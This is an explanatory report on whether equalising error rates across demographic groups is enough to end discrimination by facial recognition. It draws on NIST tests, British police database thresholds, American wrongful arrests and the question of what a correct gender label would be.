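# Whether removing bias is enough to end discrimination by facial recognition

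## What facial recognition does and why removing bias might be enough

Facial recognition systems compare faces or infer something about a person from a face. People use them to unlock phones, and police use them to look for suspects. Many of these systems make more mistakes about women, darker-skinned people and some other groups than about white men. The usual remedy is to correct the system until its error rates are similar across groups. Critics reply that a system can be equally accurate for every group and still discriminate.

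Facial recognition has no agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, lists definitions that range from confirming identity alone to inferring emotion from a face. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests this software, split its test programme into one track for systems that match identities and another for systems that analyse faces, for instance to estimate age. This report keeps that division, using "face matching" to mean deciding whether two images show the same person and "facial classification" to mean assigning a label, such as a gender, race, age or emotion, to a face.

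### From a photograph to a match

A matching system first finds the face in a picture. It then rotates, crops and shrinks the image, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A neural network, a program made up of many layers of simple arithmetic, turns the pixel values into a list of numbers called a template. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, giving some more weight than others. The numbers in a template have no plain meaning, unlike the twenty distances, such as the width of the mouth, that Woodrow Bledsoe's early system used to compare faces in the 1960s.

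Developers train the network to produce useful templates by using photographs of people whose identities they know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest form of this procedure. When two photographs show the same person, the procedure adjusts the network's parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to make their templates more alike. When the photographs show different people, it adjusts the parameters to make the templates less alike. After enough rounds, the network also produces usable templates for people outside the training set.

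Comparing two templates is the easy part. The software treats each one as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the template has numbers, and measures the distance or the angle between them. One common measure is the cosine of the angle:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows. Suppose templates had only three numbers, and three photographs gave (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The first and second would score about 0.99, and the first and third about 0.43. These similarity scores are not probabilities. Developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. A low score may mean only that one of the photographs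 was blurred.

To turn a score into an answer, the operator needs a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports two faces as the same person. Any threshold allows both false positives, where the system matches two different people, and false negatives, where it misses a true match. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. In NIST's results for March 2026, which the Federation of American Scientists cites, the best system missed one true match in 500 when comparing pairs of mugshots at a threshold that let through one false positive in a million. Accuracy falls quickly with poorer photographs. When kiosk pictures were searched against visa photographs, the misses rose to about one in 30.

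The choice of threshold has caused public disputes. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80 per cent, it matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 per cent for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with an unsafe default and little guidance was itself dangerous.

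### Three tasks

Verification compares one face with one stored face, such as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it. A false negative locks the owner out, and a false positive lets a stranger in.

Identification compares one face with many. For example, a casino might check each arriving guest against its list of banned patrons. The size of the list matters because every extra entry is another chance of a false positive. At a rate of one in a million per comparison, a search through 19 million photographs would produce about 19 false positives on average. British police can search roughly 19 million custody images in their national database, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that system reports around 25,000 searches a month.

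According to the National Physical Laboratory (2025), an identification search generally has settings for how many top candidates to return and how similar a candidate must be to appear at all. The National Academies report that criminal investigators usually don't use the similarity setting. Their software returns the most similar faces it can find, whether or not the wanted person is in the database, and an officer looks through them. The decisive error may therefore be the officer's, in accepting the wrong candidate.

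Classification assigns a label to a face from a single photograph. A shop's advertising screen might classify a passer-by as a woman in her thirties and pick an advertisement to suit. The early steps resemble those of matching, but the network's last layer produces a score for each label on a list the developer chose in advance, and the system outputs the highest-scoring label. A gender classifier with two labels will assign one of them to every face it receives, unless its developer has added a way to return no label.

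The tasks also differ in what counts as an error. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so the Federation of American Scientists calls matching a problem with an "objectively correct solution". A classifier is wrong when its output disagrees with the ground truth, which is the label that someone treated as correct when training or scoring the system. A birth certificate can usually settle the label for age, but it is less obvious what could settle it for gender, race or emotion.

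### Bias and the places to reduce it

In work on facial recognition, bias usually means a difference in error rates between groups, which is narrower than the everyday sense of unfairness. A matching system's false positive rate for a group is the share of comparisons between different members of that group that score above a chosen threshold. The system has a bias in false positives if this rate is higher for one group than for another at the same threshold. The same definition applies to false negatives and to the share of labels a classifier gets wrong. A matching system can be biased in both false positives and false negatives, and a change that reduces one bias may increase the other. Discrimination is a broader notion, and the two sides disagree about whether it reduces to bias in this sense.

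Debiasing means making the error rates differ less. Developers and operators can attempt it in three places.

Removing bias starts with the training data, because a network trained on few faces from some group may not learn the features that tell its members apart. The remedy is to add more faces from that group, which need not belong to real people. Brian Brackeen, who founded the facial recognition company Kairos, said in YES! Magazine's *Can Facial Recognition Overcome Its Racial Bias?* (2020) that developers could generate artificial faces: "We can create a million Black men, a million Asian men". Companies would then not have to find enough people willing to give up their photographs.

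Developers can also change the model's architecture or the quantity that training minimises, so that errors on a small group count for more. The third option is to adjust the threshold, which is the only one open to a customer who cannot retrain the software. A stricter threshold for everyone can push false positives so low that the gap between groups hardly matters, but it also causes more missed matches. A separate threshold for each group could in principle equalise the rates, but the system or its operator would first have to know which group each person belongs to.

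### The sufficiency argument

Advocates of debiasing seldom set out their reasoning in steps. Put that way, it has three premises:

1. The discriminatory effects of facial recognition come from its being wrong more often about some groups than about others.
2. Developers and operators can remove those differences.
3. Removing them neither leaves nor creates comparable discriminatory harm.

So debiasing is enough to end the discriminatory effects. The word "comparable" allows for some minor unfairness to remain, but a person who accepted the three premises could still reasonably call the problem solved.

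The best-known cases make the first premise plausible. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after a system matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States up to March 2026, mostly of Black people. False negatives also cause harm. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, describes how Uber's identity check failed to recognise drivers who were undergoing gender transition, and the company's system then suspended their accounts. In each case it seems that a correct answer would have prevented the harm, although the false match was not the only problem in Gatlin's case, since the police later admitted that they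 had steered the victim towards identifying him.

Testing can largely settle the second premise, at least for a given system, set of photographs and list of groups. The third premise concerns how people will use the corrected system and what it will do to them, so error rates cannot establish it. It also does not follow from the first premise. Even if every discriminatory effect so far had come from an error, a police force that had distrusted an unreliable tool might use a reliable one far more often, and against the same neighbourhoods as before.

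### Why the argument attracts people

Removing bias appeals partly because it turns a moral complaint into a familiar engineering task. A team can lower an error rate, publish it and compare it with a rival's. West and colleagues criticize studies of bias for often choosing a definition that is easy to put into technical terms, such as an uneven distribution of errors, but that ease also explains the attraction. Face matching also has correct answers, so lowering the worse error rate to the level of the better one makes the product more accurate as well as fairer.

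If removing bias is enough, a vendor can keep selling its product and fix the problem in the next version. When the British tests found that a system made by Cognitec had higher error rates for some groups, the company's marketing manager told Biometric Update that upgrades since the tested version had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

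Removing bias appeals to governments because they want to keep a tool that finds suspects and missing children while meeting their legal duties on equality. Police in New Delhi used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, responded to the tests by buying a new algorithm and said, "We want to remove bias in facial recognition algorithms entirely". A minister told Parliament that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no statistically significant bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, asked whether police had to keep to those settings. In November 2026 the government went beyond the technical remedy when the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

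Regulators may also prefer debiasing because it spares them some hard decisions. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology examined European Union policy for EDRi, a digital rights organisation, and found that it put debiasing forward as the main answer to discrimination by AI. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?* reports their view that this moves political questions into technical design, where companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have dealt with it.

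### The opposing thesis

Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, rejected the idea that removing bias is enough. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), he argued that even a system able to map every human face with "technical perfection" would remain "irredeemably discriminatory", because the problem is attaching numbers to faces at all.

The dispute had taken shape over the previous two years. In August 2017, Hassein's *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) started from the software's documented failure to detect Black faces but, as his title indicates, rejected the usual remedy of inclusion. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the unequal error rates widely known. In April 2019, *Discriminating Systems* objected that automated gender classification raises problems "irrespective of" its accuracy. San Francisco banned its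 police and other city agencies from using facial recognition that May, and the AI Now Institute's *San Francisco banned facial recognition tech. Here's why other cities should too* (2019) answered "Not necessarily" to the question of whether a completely debiased system would stop harming society. By December, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) was describing a movement that pressed researchers to look past the mathematics to how people would use their inventions.

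Critics of debiasing make two claims that need different evidence. The moderate claim is that debiasing is not enough. To establish it, a critic has to find one serious discriminatory harm that persists when error rates are equal, and can still support equal error rates. West and colleagues accept that better performance might be a necessary step, but add that some problems have no technical solution. EDRi would keep debiasing for the narrow applications it suits.

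Where police act on a false match, preventing the match may well prevent a wrongful arrest, which makes it hard to defend the strong claim that debiasing is useless. The other strong claim, that debiasing is harmful, has more support. West and colleagues warn that repairing a system without regard to its use "can actively cause harm", and they cite a project that collected transgender YouTubers' videos without consent to train recognition software. But to show that debiasing does harm on the whole, and not just that it can, a critic would have to compare the corrected system with what people would otherwise have faced, which might be the faulty system or no system.

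If Stark's thesis is true, the moderate claim follows, but the strong claim does not, because a system could be irredeemably discriminatory and still harm fewer people once it made fewer false matches. His call for a ban on almost all practical uses also depends on his judgement that the risks vastly outweigh the benefits, and he accepts a possible exception for a tightly regulated aid for people with impaired sight.

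## Unequal error rates and how far they can be removed

Some good evidence supports the second premise of the sufficiency argument, that developers and operators can remove the differences in error rates. One vendor quickly fixed a notorious failure, and matching systems make far fewer mistakes overall than they did in 2020. The gaps between groups have been harder to reduce. British police adopted a setting that narrowed them but dropped it within weeks because it produced too few leads.

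### Gender Shades and the first repairs

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran them through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. One classifier mislabelled 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women, while none mislabelled more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would mislabel about half of the faces, so that classifier was only moderately better than chance for darker-skinned women, though nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men.

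Buolamwini and Gebru found this because they reported each combination of gender and skin type separately. A single figure for all women would have mixed the errors on darker-skinned women with the much rarer errors on lighter-skinned women.

Microsoft then balanced its training data and quickly made its classifier far more accurate for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is about as strong as the case for debiasing gets, because the company shrank a gap that outsiders had measured, and no one had to give up the product.

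However, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately software labels gender, so the 34.7 per cent error rate does not measure how often police software mistakes one Black woman for another. A network could label a woman as a man and still correctly match two photographs of her, so we can infer little about matching from a repair to the gender classifier.

In its 2019 study of matching, NIST urged caution in drawing conclusions from the earlier research, including Buolamwini's. But it also found that most matching systems differed in accuracy between populations, as Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* reported at the time.

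Vendors' representatives accept that error rates differ between demographic groups in laboratory tests but dispute that this matters outside them. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* compares the accuracy of face matching to that of automated fingerprint comparison. The association, a trade body, says it knows of no American case in which demographic differences in widely used algorithms have affected a high-risk use. It attributes this partly to human analysts reviewing the results. Its argument depends on how small the differences have become and how reliably people catch the mistakes.

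### What tests of matching find now

The Federation of American Scientists reports that overall error rates in NIST's tests fell between 2020 and 2025, by a factor of three for comparing two good frontal photographs and by a factor of five for searching a database of mugshots. In the search test, which used 1.6 million mugshots, the best system missed about one true match in 2,000 when set so that about one search in 300 returned the wrong person.

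NIST also measures how errors vary between groups. To estimate false positives, it compares more than a billion pairs of good-quality photographs of different people. The images come with each person's age, gender and country of origin, and NIST uses country as a rough stand-in for race. In the results the Federation analysed, both people in a pair had the same sex, age group and region of birth. This makes the test harder than pairing strangers at random, since two elderly women from one region are more likely to look alike than an elderly woman and a young man.

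Missed matches varied little between groups, but false positives varied widely. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The rate can be higher still for people who belong to more than one of these groups. In the best system, it ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65, which the Federation calculates as a 358-fold difference.

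The 358-fold figure is somewhat uncertain. NIST has fewer photographs of narrow groups such as West African women over 65, so the estimate for each is noisy, and the ratio of two such estimates is noisier still. The 23-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from broader groups and an average over ten systems, but cameras and lighting differ between countries, and officials may attach the wrong name to a photograph more often in some countries than in others. If two photographs of one woman are filed under different names and a system correctly matches them, the match is counted as a false positive.

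Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that his company finds error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5 in practice. He has an interest in a low number, and the Federation gives no data to support it, but the difference between 1.5 and 23 shows how much the result depends on the method. NIST's tests could also understate the gaps, because its photographs resemble those from a passport check and there is some evidence that gaps between groups widen as photo quality falls. Nobody has a large collection of surveillance pictures with known identities and demographic details to check this.

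The Federation's detailed figures date from March 2025. It says more recent NIST data on somewhat different tasks shows similar levels of bias.

The Federation checked whether vendors were closing the gaps by looking at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. For each company, it calculated whether three ratios (West African to Eastern European, female to male, and old to young) tended to rise or fall over time. All three fell for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing. SenseTime's bias increased, and the other companies had mixed results. So vendors can probably reduce the ratios, as the second premise requires, but the ratios do not automatically fall when a product becomes more accurate.

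### Absolute and relative gaps

A vendor and a critic can look at the same results and disagree about whether bias has fallen, because there are two ordinary ways to compare error rates. If one group's rate is e₁ and another's is a smaller e₂, then

absolute gap = e₁ − e₂

relative gap = e₁ / e₂

Suppose a system makes 23 false positives per million comparisons for one group and one per million for another. A new version cuts both rates to a tenth, to 2.3 and 0.1 per million. The difference between the groups has fallen from 22 per million to 2.2, but the first group's rate is still 23 times the second's.

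The absolute gap is what matters to somebody unlocking a phone, and at these rates it is negligible. It may not be negligible for a police database. If the better version persuades police to run twenty times as many comparisons, the first group's false positives will rise from 23 to 46. The Federation makes the general point that a more accurate system can produce more errors because people use it more. It also argues that a large relative gap on good photographs may predict a large absolute gap on bad ones, where errors of every kind are common.

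Raising the threshold shrinks the absolute gap between two groups' false positive rates but can widen the relative gap, as a simple model shows. Assume that similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, but that the average is half a standard deviation higher in group B because the network scores its members as slightly more alike. With the threshold two standard deviations above group A's average, about 2,300 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false positive in group A and about 6,700 in group B. At four standard deviations, the numbers drop to about 3 and 23, so group B's rate rises from about three times group A's to about seven times.

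| Threshold (standard deviations above group A's average) | False positives per 100,000, group A | False positives per 100,000, group B | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 6,681 | 4,406 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 23.3 | 20.1 | 7.3 |

The stricter threshold has nearly eliminated the absolute gap in error rates but more than doubled the relative gap. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but this pattern explains how an operator can report that a strict setting has nearly eliminated unequal harm while a tester reports a higher ratio, and both be right. An operator who relies on the threshold also leaves the network's underlying weakness in place, so the absolute gap will return if anyone lowers the threshold again.

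### Why balanced photographs do not guarantee equal errors

Training data certainly accounts for some of the bias. In a 2011 study cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, the developers' location should not have mattered. Most likely, each group of developers trained its algorithms on the faces it had most of. Early collections of faces were often unbalanced. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential collection of Yahoo! news photographs, 77.5 per cent of the images were of men.

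Balancing the numbers is therefore sensible, but the photographs can still differ between groups in other ways. The BUPT-Balancedface collection has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis showed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame, so a network would still be trained on different conditions for different groups. Someone who knew about the difference in size could correct it. It is harder to correct for all the ways photographs from different countries may differ, which include lighting, cameras, posing and others that nobody has thought to check.

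Even carefully balanced training data may not equalise error rates. The Federation describes experiments in which balanced data still gave unequal results between men and women or between races, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer and more accurate results. The reasons are not fully understood. Hair covers more of the face in some groups than in others, and a man with an unusual beard may be easy to recognise until he shaves it off. Darker skin may need different lighting to show the structure of the face, so the camera may lose information before the network receives the image.

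The database being searched is another source of unequal error, and retraining the network doesn't remove it. Suppose false positives happen only within a group. If f is the chance of a false positive in one comparison and n is the number of photographs of that group in the database, then

expected false positives per search ≈ f × n

An algorithm with equal error rates per comparison can still produce unequal errors per search. Suppose false matches occur only between people of the same group, at a rate of one in ten million comparisons for every group, so the matching software has no bias. A person whose group has two million photographs in the database can expect 0.2 false positives per search, while a person whose group has one million can expect 0.1. A police database holds photographs of people whom police have arrested, so the size of each group in it depends partly on past policing.

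Another proposal, to "blind" the model to race or gender, would not prevent the false positives in NIST's comparisons. A matching network receives only pixels, so there is no entry for race to delete. Blinding would have to mean training the network until nobody could work out a person's group from the template. But these false positives occur between people of the same sex, age group and region, and erasing a characteristic that both people share does nothing to separate them. The network must instead capture more of the detail that distinguishes one West African woman from another. Blinding could even increase errors, because the shape of a brow or jaw may carry information about both the group and the individual, and removing it would make people harder to tell apart.

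The Federation concludes that current technology cannot entirely eliminate the differences in error rates, especially with poor photographs and large databases. The British government has been more optimistic.

### The British police database

British police have been able to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database by face for more than a decade, and they upgraded the software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, and varying performance between racial groups.

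The government then commissioned a fuller test, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software in use, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. Cognitec had released that version in 2020 and had updated the software several times since, as Biometric Update pointed out, so some of the error the laboratory measured came from using an old version.

The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who is not in the database nonetheless returns a possible match. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, gives the rates as 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, adds 9.9 per cent for Black women. The Morning Star reports that the figures for the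 three racial groups come from the lower of the settings tested. Multiplying each rate by 1,000 shows what they would mean in use:

| Person searched for, not in the database | False positive rate | Expected false positives in 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

An average error rate would hide most of this disparity. If 1,000 such searches included 800 for white people, 100 for Asian people and 100 for Black people, the expected number of false positives would be 0.32 + 4 + 5.5, or just under ten. That is an unremarkable overall rate of about 1 per cent, but about 97 per cent of the errors would fall on Asian and Black people, who made up a fifth of the searches.

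The Home Office described the results more mildly. It said that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person was in the database, and that it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Both statements can be true, since a loose threshold helps the software find the right person but also lets in more false matches.

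Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, report that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, over a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold in response. Its documents record that the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it disappointing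 that nobody had told the office earlier.

After the police raised the threshold, about 420 in every 1,000 searches no longer returned a possible match. False positives at the laboratory's rates cannot explain most of that loss. Even if all 1,000 searches had been for Black women who were not in the database, the lower test setting would have produced only about 99 false positives. One possibility is that the higher threshold discarded many correct matches, in which case reducing bias this way left many suspects unidentified. The other is that real police photographs produce many more false positives than the laboratory's did, so the leads the forces complained of losing would mostly have pointed to the wrong people. The published figures do not show which explanation is right. The Home Office and the police chiefs also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, so the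 lower test setting may not have matched it.

Either way, the episode is evidence against a simple reading of the second premise. The operators used a method that reduced the bias, then chose to stop using it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias.

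The government says its new algorithm will remove the conflict. The algorithm comes from Idemia, one of the three companies whose ratios fell in all of the Federation's comparisons. The Home Office says it can be used at settings without significant bias, based on the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which also found that the algorithm searched accurately at those settings. If that holds up in use, police would have less need to choose between many leads and fair ones than they did with Cognitec's software.

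It is unclear whether police are using the replacement algorithm yet. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026, but in February the minister responsible still said, in a written parliamentary answer titled *Biometrics*, that the test would take place "in the coming months" (Hanson, 2026). Police inspectors were still describing a biased algorithm in November 2026, which suggests that the replacement had not taken over during the period they examined.

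A test that finds "no statistically significant bias" can also miss a large relative gap between groups when errors are rare. A difference is statistically significant if it is larger than chance would easily produce. Suppose the true false positive rates for two groups are 1 in 20,000 and 23 in 20,000, and a tester runs 1,000 searches for each. The expected numbers of false positives are 0.05 and 1.15. About three times in ten, the tester will see no false positives in either group. A result of one against none, which is also likely, would not be significant. In both cases the test would miss the 23-fold gap, although it would correctly establish that errors were rare for everyone.

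The same caution applies to an earlier test of NeoFace, the NEC system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. ID Tech reported that the test produced one false positive at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64, and that this "completely eliminated" the possibility of demographic bias. But the higher threshold eliminated only the false positives in that test. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* makes the more careful claim that the differences are not statistically significant at some settings.

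In live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Hanson reports a false alert rate of one in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list, and no significant differences by gender, age or ethnicity at the settings police use. He adds that the rate in practice has been far lower. At the tested rate, a camera that scanned 60,000 faces would produce about ten false alerts. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live systems in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that one force, Essex, had paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. A national laboratory's clearance of one product at one setting evidently doesn't rule out such risks for every force.

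### From a false match to an arrest

A false positive does not put anybody in a cell by itself. For that to happen, an officer has to accept the wrong candidate and then act without finding the evidence that would clear them. One can write the chance that a search ends in a wrongful arrest as a product:

P(wrongful arrest) = p × a × c

The chance that a search leads to a wrongful arrest is p × a × c, where p is the chance that the search returns a wrong person, a is the chance that the officer accepts that person as the suspect, and c is the chance that the police then make an arrest. Debiasing affects p, while training and rules about evidence affect a and c. If a and c are the same for every group, a group with 23 times the false positives will have 23 times the wrongful arrests per search. Better rules that halve c would halve wrongful arrests in every group but leave that disparity unchanged.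 Equalising p would remove it.

Human review may well not correct the software's unequal error rates. People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, so an officer may be more likely to accept a wrong candidate from another race. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that human review catches enough mistakes in general. It argues that the software tends to fail on difficult photographs, where people fail too, in reply to a commentator who finds it "stunningly easy" to design procedures that remove the effect of biased software. In some experiments, adding a person's judgement to the software's made the result less accurate. This evidence weakens the Security Industry Association's assurance that an analyst will intervene.

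The American wrongful arrests combined software errors with poor police work. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft from a shop after the software matched him to a dim surveillance image. They had no eyewitness, so they showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. They didn't check his alibi. The police chief at the time later called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The software made the first mistake, but a person would also have struggled with such a poor image, and the employee's identification added almost no independent evidence.

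Police were more clearly careless in the case of Porcha Woodruff. They held her for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A system with equal error rates might still have returned her as a possible match, but anyone who compared her with the footage could have ruled her out.

Rules on how police use facial recognition do not always prevent mistaken arrests. New York's police department requires a specialist unit to review matches and tells investigators to treat them only as leads. Its officers still arrested Trevis Williams after the software suggested him and the victim picked him from a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. The line-up was not independent of the software. A search selects people who resemble the culprit,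 so a witness who then sees one of them is more likely than usual to mistake that person for the culprit too.

In these cases, avoiding the false match would probably have prevented the arrest, so false positives are worth reducing. It is harder to tell how many arrests came from *unequal* error rates. Most of the nine documented cases in the United States involved Black people, as one would expect if false positives fall mainly on them. But police might also search for Black suspects more often, and nine cases are too few to separate the two effects. One white victim, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail after a match connected her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Equal error rates across groups would not have protected her unless errors also became rarer.

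The software's error rate sometimes hardly matters, because police search with a photograph of someone other than the suspect, and no laboratory measures how an algorithm performs in that case. One American detective got no results from a blurry image, decided that the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

British police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match. In one well-known case, live cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

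At the Home Secretary's request, the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, examined the database searches and published its findings in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). In each of those roughly 215,000 searches, somebody had to decide whether a face was the right one. The 74 per cent is well above the 56 per cent that the police chiefs had recorded before they briefly raised the threshold, although the two figures may not count searches in the same way.

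The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found problems with how officers used retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which means searching with existing images. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred photographs or photographs with several faces.

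Eleven months earlier, the Home Office had said that review by trained staff would keep the algorithm's bias out of investigations, and police had reissued the training to ensure that it did. The inspectors' findings suggest that this safeguard was weakest in some of the same cases as the software. A blurred photograph makes a false match more likely, and an officer who treats the result as evidence is unlikely to look for a reason to reject it.

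CaraComp reports that forces were also failing to log some of their searches. Without a record of the photograph, the candidates and what became of them, a force cannot work out its own false positive rate for any group. The Home Office will need the same records to keep its promise to monitor how fairly the new algorithm performs once police are using it.

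## What a correct gender label would be

Mistakes are harder to count in automatic gender recognition, which assigns a gender to a face, than in face matching. To count them, Buolamwini and Gebru first had to sort the faces into women and men. Few people would dispute their labels for members of parliament. For some other faces, though, the right label depends on what a gender label should describe, and developers have seldom specified that.

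### Four things a label could report

The label could be the sex recorded at birth, the "male" or "female" that someone enters on a birth certificate after looking at the baby's body. Intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the typical pattern of either sex, usually get one of the same two entries.

A gender label could report gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. Transgender (trans) people have an identity that differs from the sex on their birth certificate, while cisgender people have one that matches it. Non-binary people do not identify simply as a man or a woman. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) holds that identity determines gender, so someone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. Philosophers have debated this account for decades, and some define gender by social position or behaviour instead.

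Two other candidates for the correct label are gender expression and perceived gender. Gender expression is how people present themselves through clothes, hair and make-up. Perceived gender is the gender someone else takes them to be, so it varies with who is judging and what information that person has. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) give the example of a cisgender woman called Alex. People may assume she is a man when they read her name and a woman when they meet her.

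For most people all four agree, which makes the differences easy to overlook. But imagine a trans woman with long hair and make-up whom strangers usually take for a man. Imagine also a non-binary person with a female birth certificate who mixes men's and women's clothes, and whom strangers take for a woman. Lastly, imagine a cisgender woman with cropped hair and a heavy jaw whom strangers often take for a man. A classifier that never failed at its own task would label them as follows:

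| Target | Trans woman | Non-binary person | Masculine-looking woman | Complaint that survives perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | Male | Female | Female | Anyone who uses the label as a gender misgenders the trans woman and the non-binary person, and it may reveal that she is trans |
| Gender identity | Woman | Non-binary | Woman | The system decides without asking, and may disclose something private |
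| Gender expression | Feminine | Mixed | Masculine | The label describes a style, and anyone who reads "masculine" as "man" misgenders the third woman |
| Gender strangers perceive | Man | Woman | Man | The system repeats the strangers' mistakes about all three |

To misgender someone is to treat or describe them as a gender they don't identify as. Only the classifier for gender identity labels all three people correctly, but gender identity is the one target that isn't visible in a photograph. The other targets are at least partly visible, but even a perfect classifier for any of them would misgender some people. The masculine-looking woman is cisgender, so the problem isn't limited to trans people.

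### The target researchers chose

For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Keyes judged that 55 of them (94.8 per cent) relied, openly or by implication, on the belief that there are only two genders, 42 (72.4 per cent) on the belief that nobody can change their gender, and 35 (60.3 per cent) on the belief that gender lies in the body.

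Together, those beliefs nearly describe sex recorded at birth. Much of the field therefore seems to have tried to classify people by sex and called it gender. Of the papers mainly about gender, 82.1 per cent treated it as physiological, compared with only 40 per cent of those that used gender to test a more general technique. Many of the latter did not discuss what gender was.

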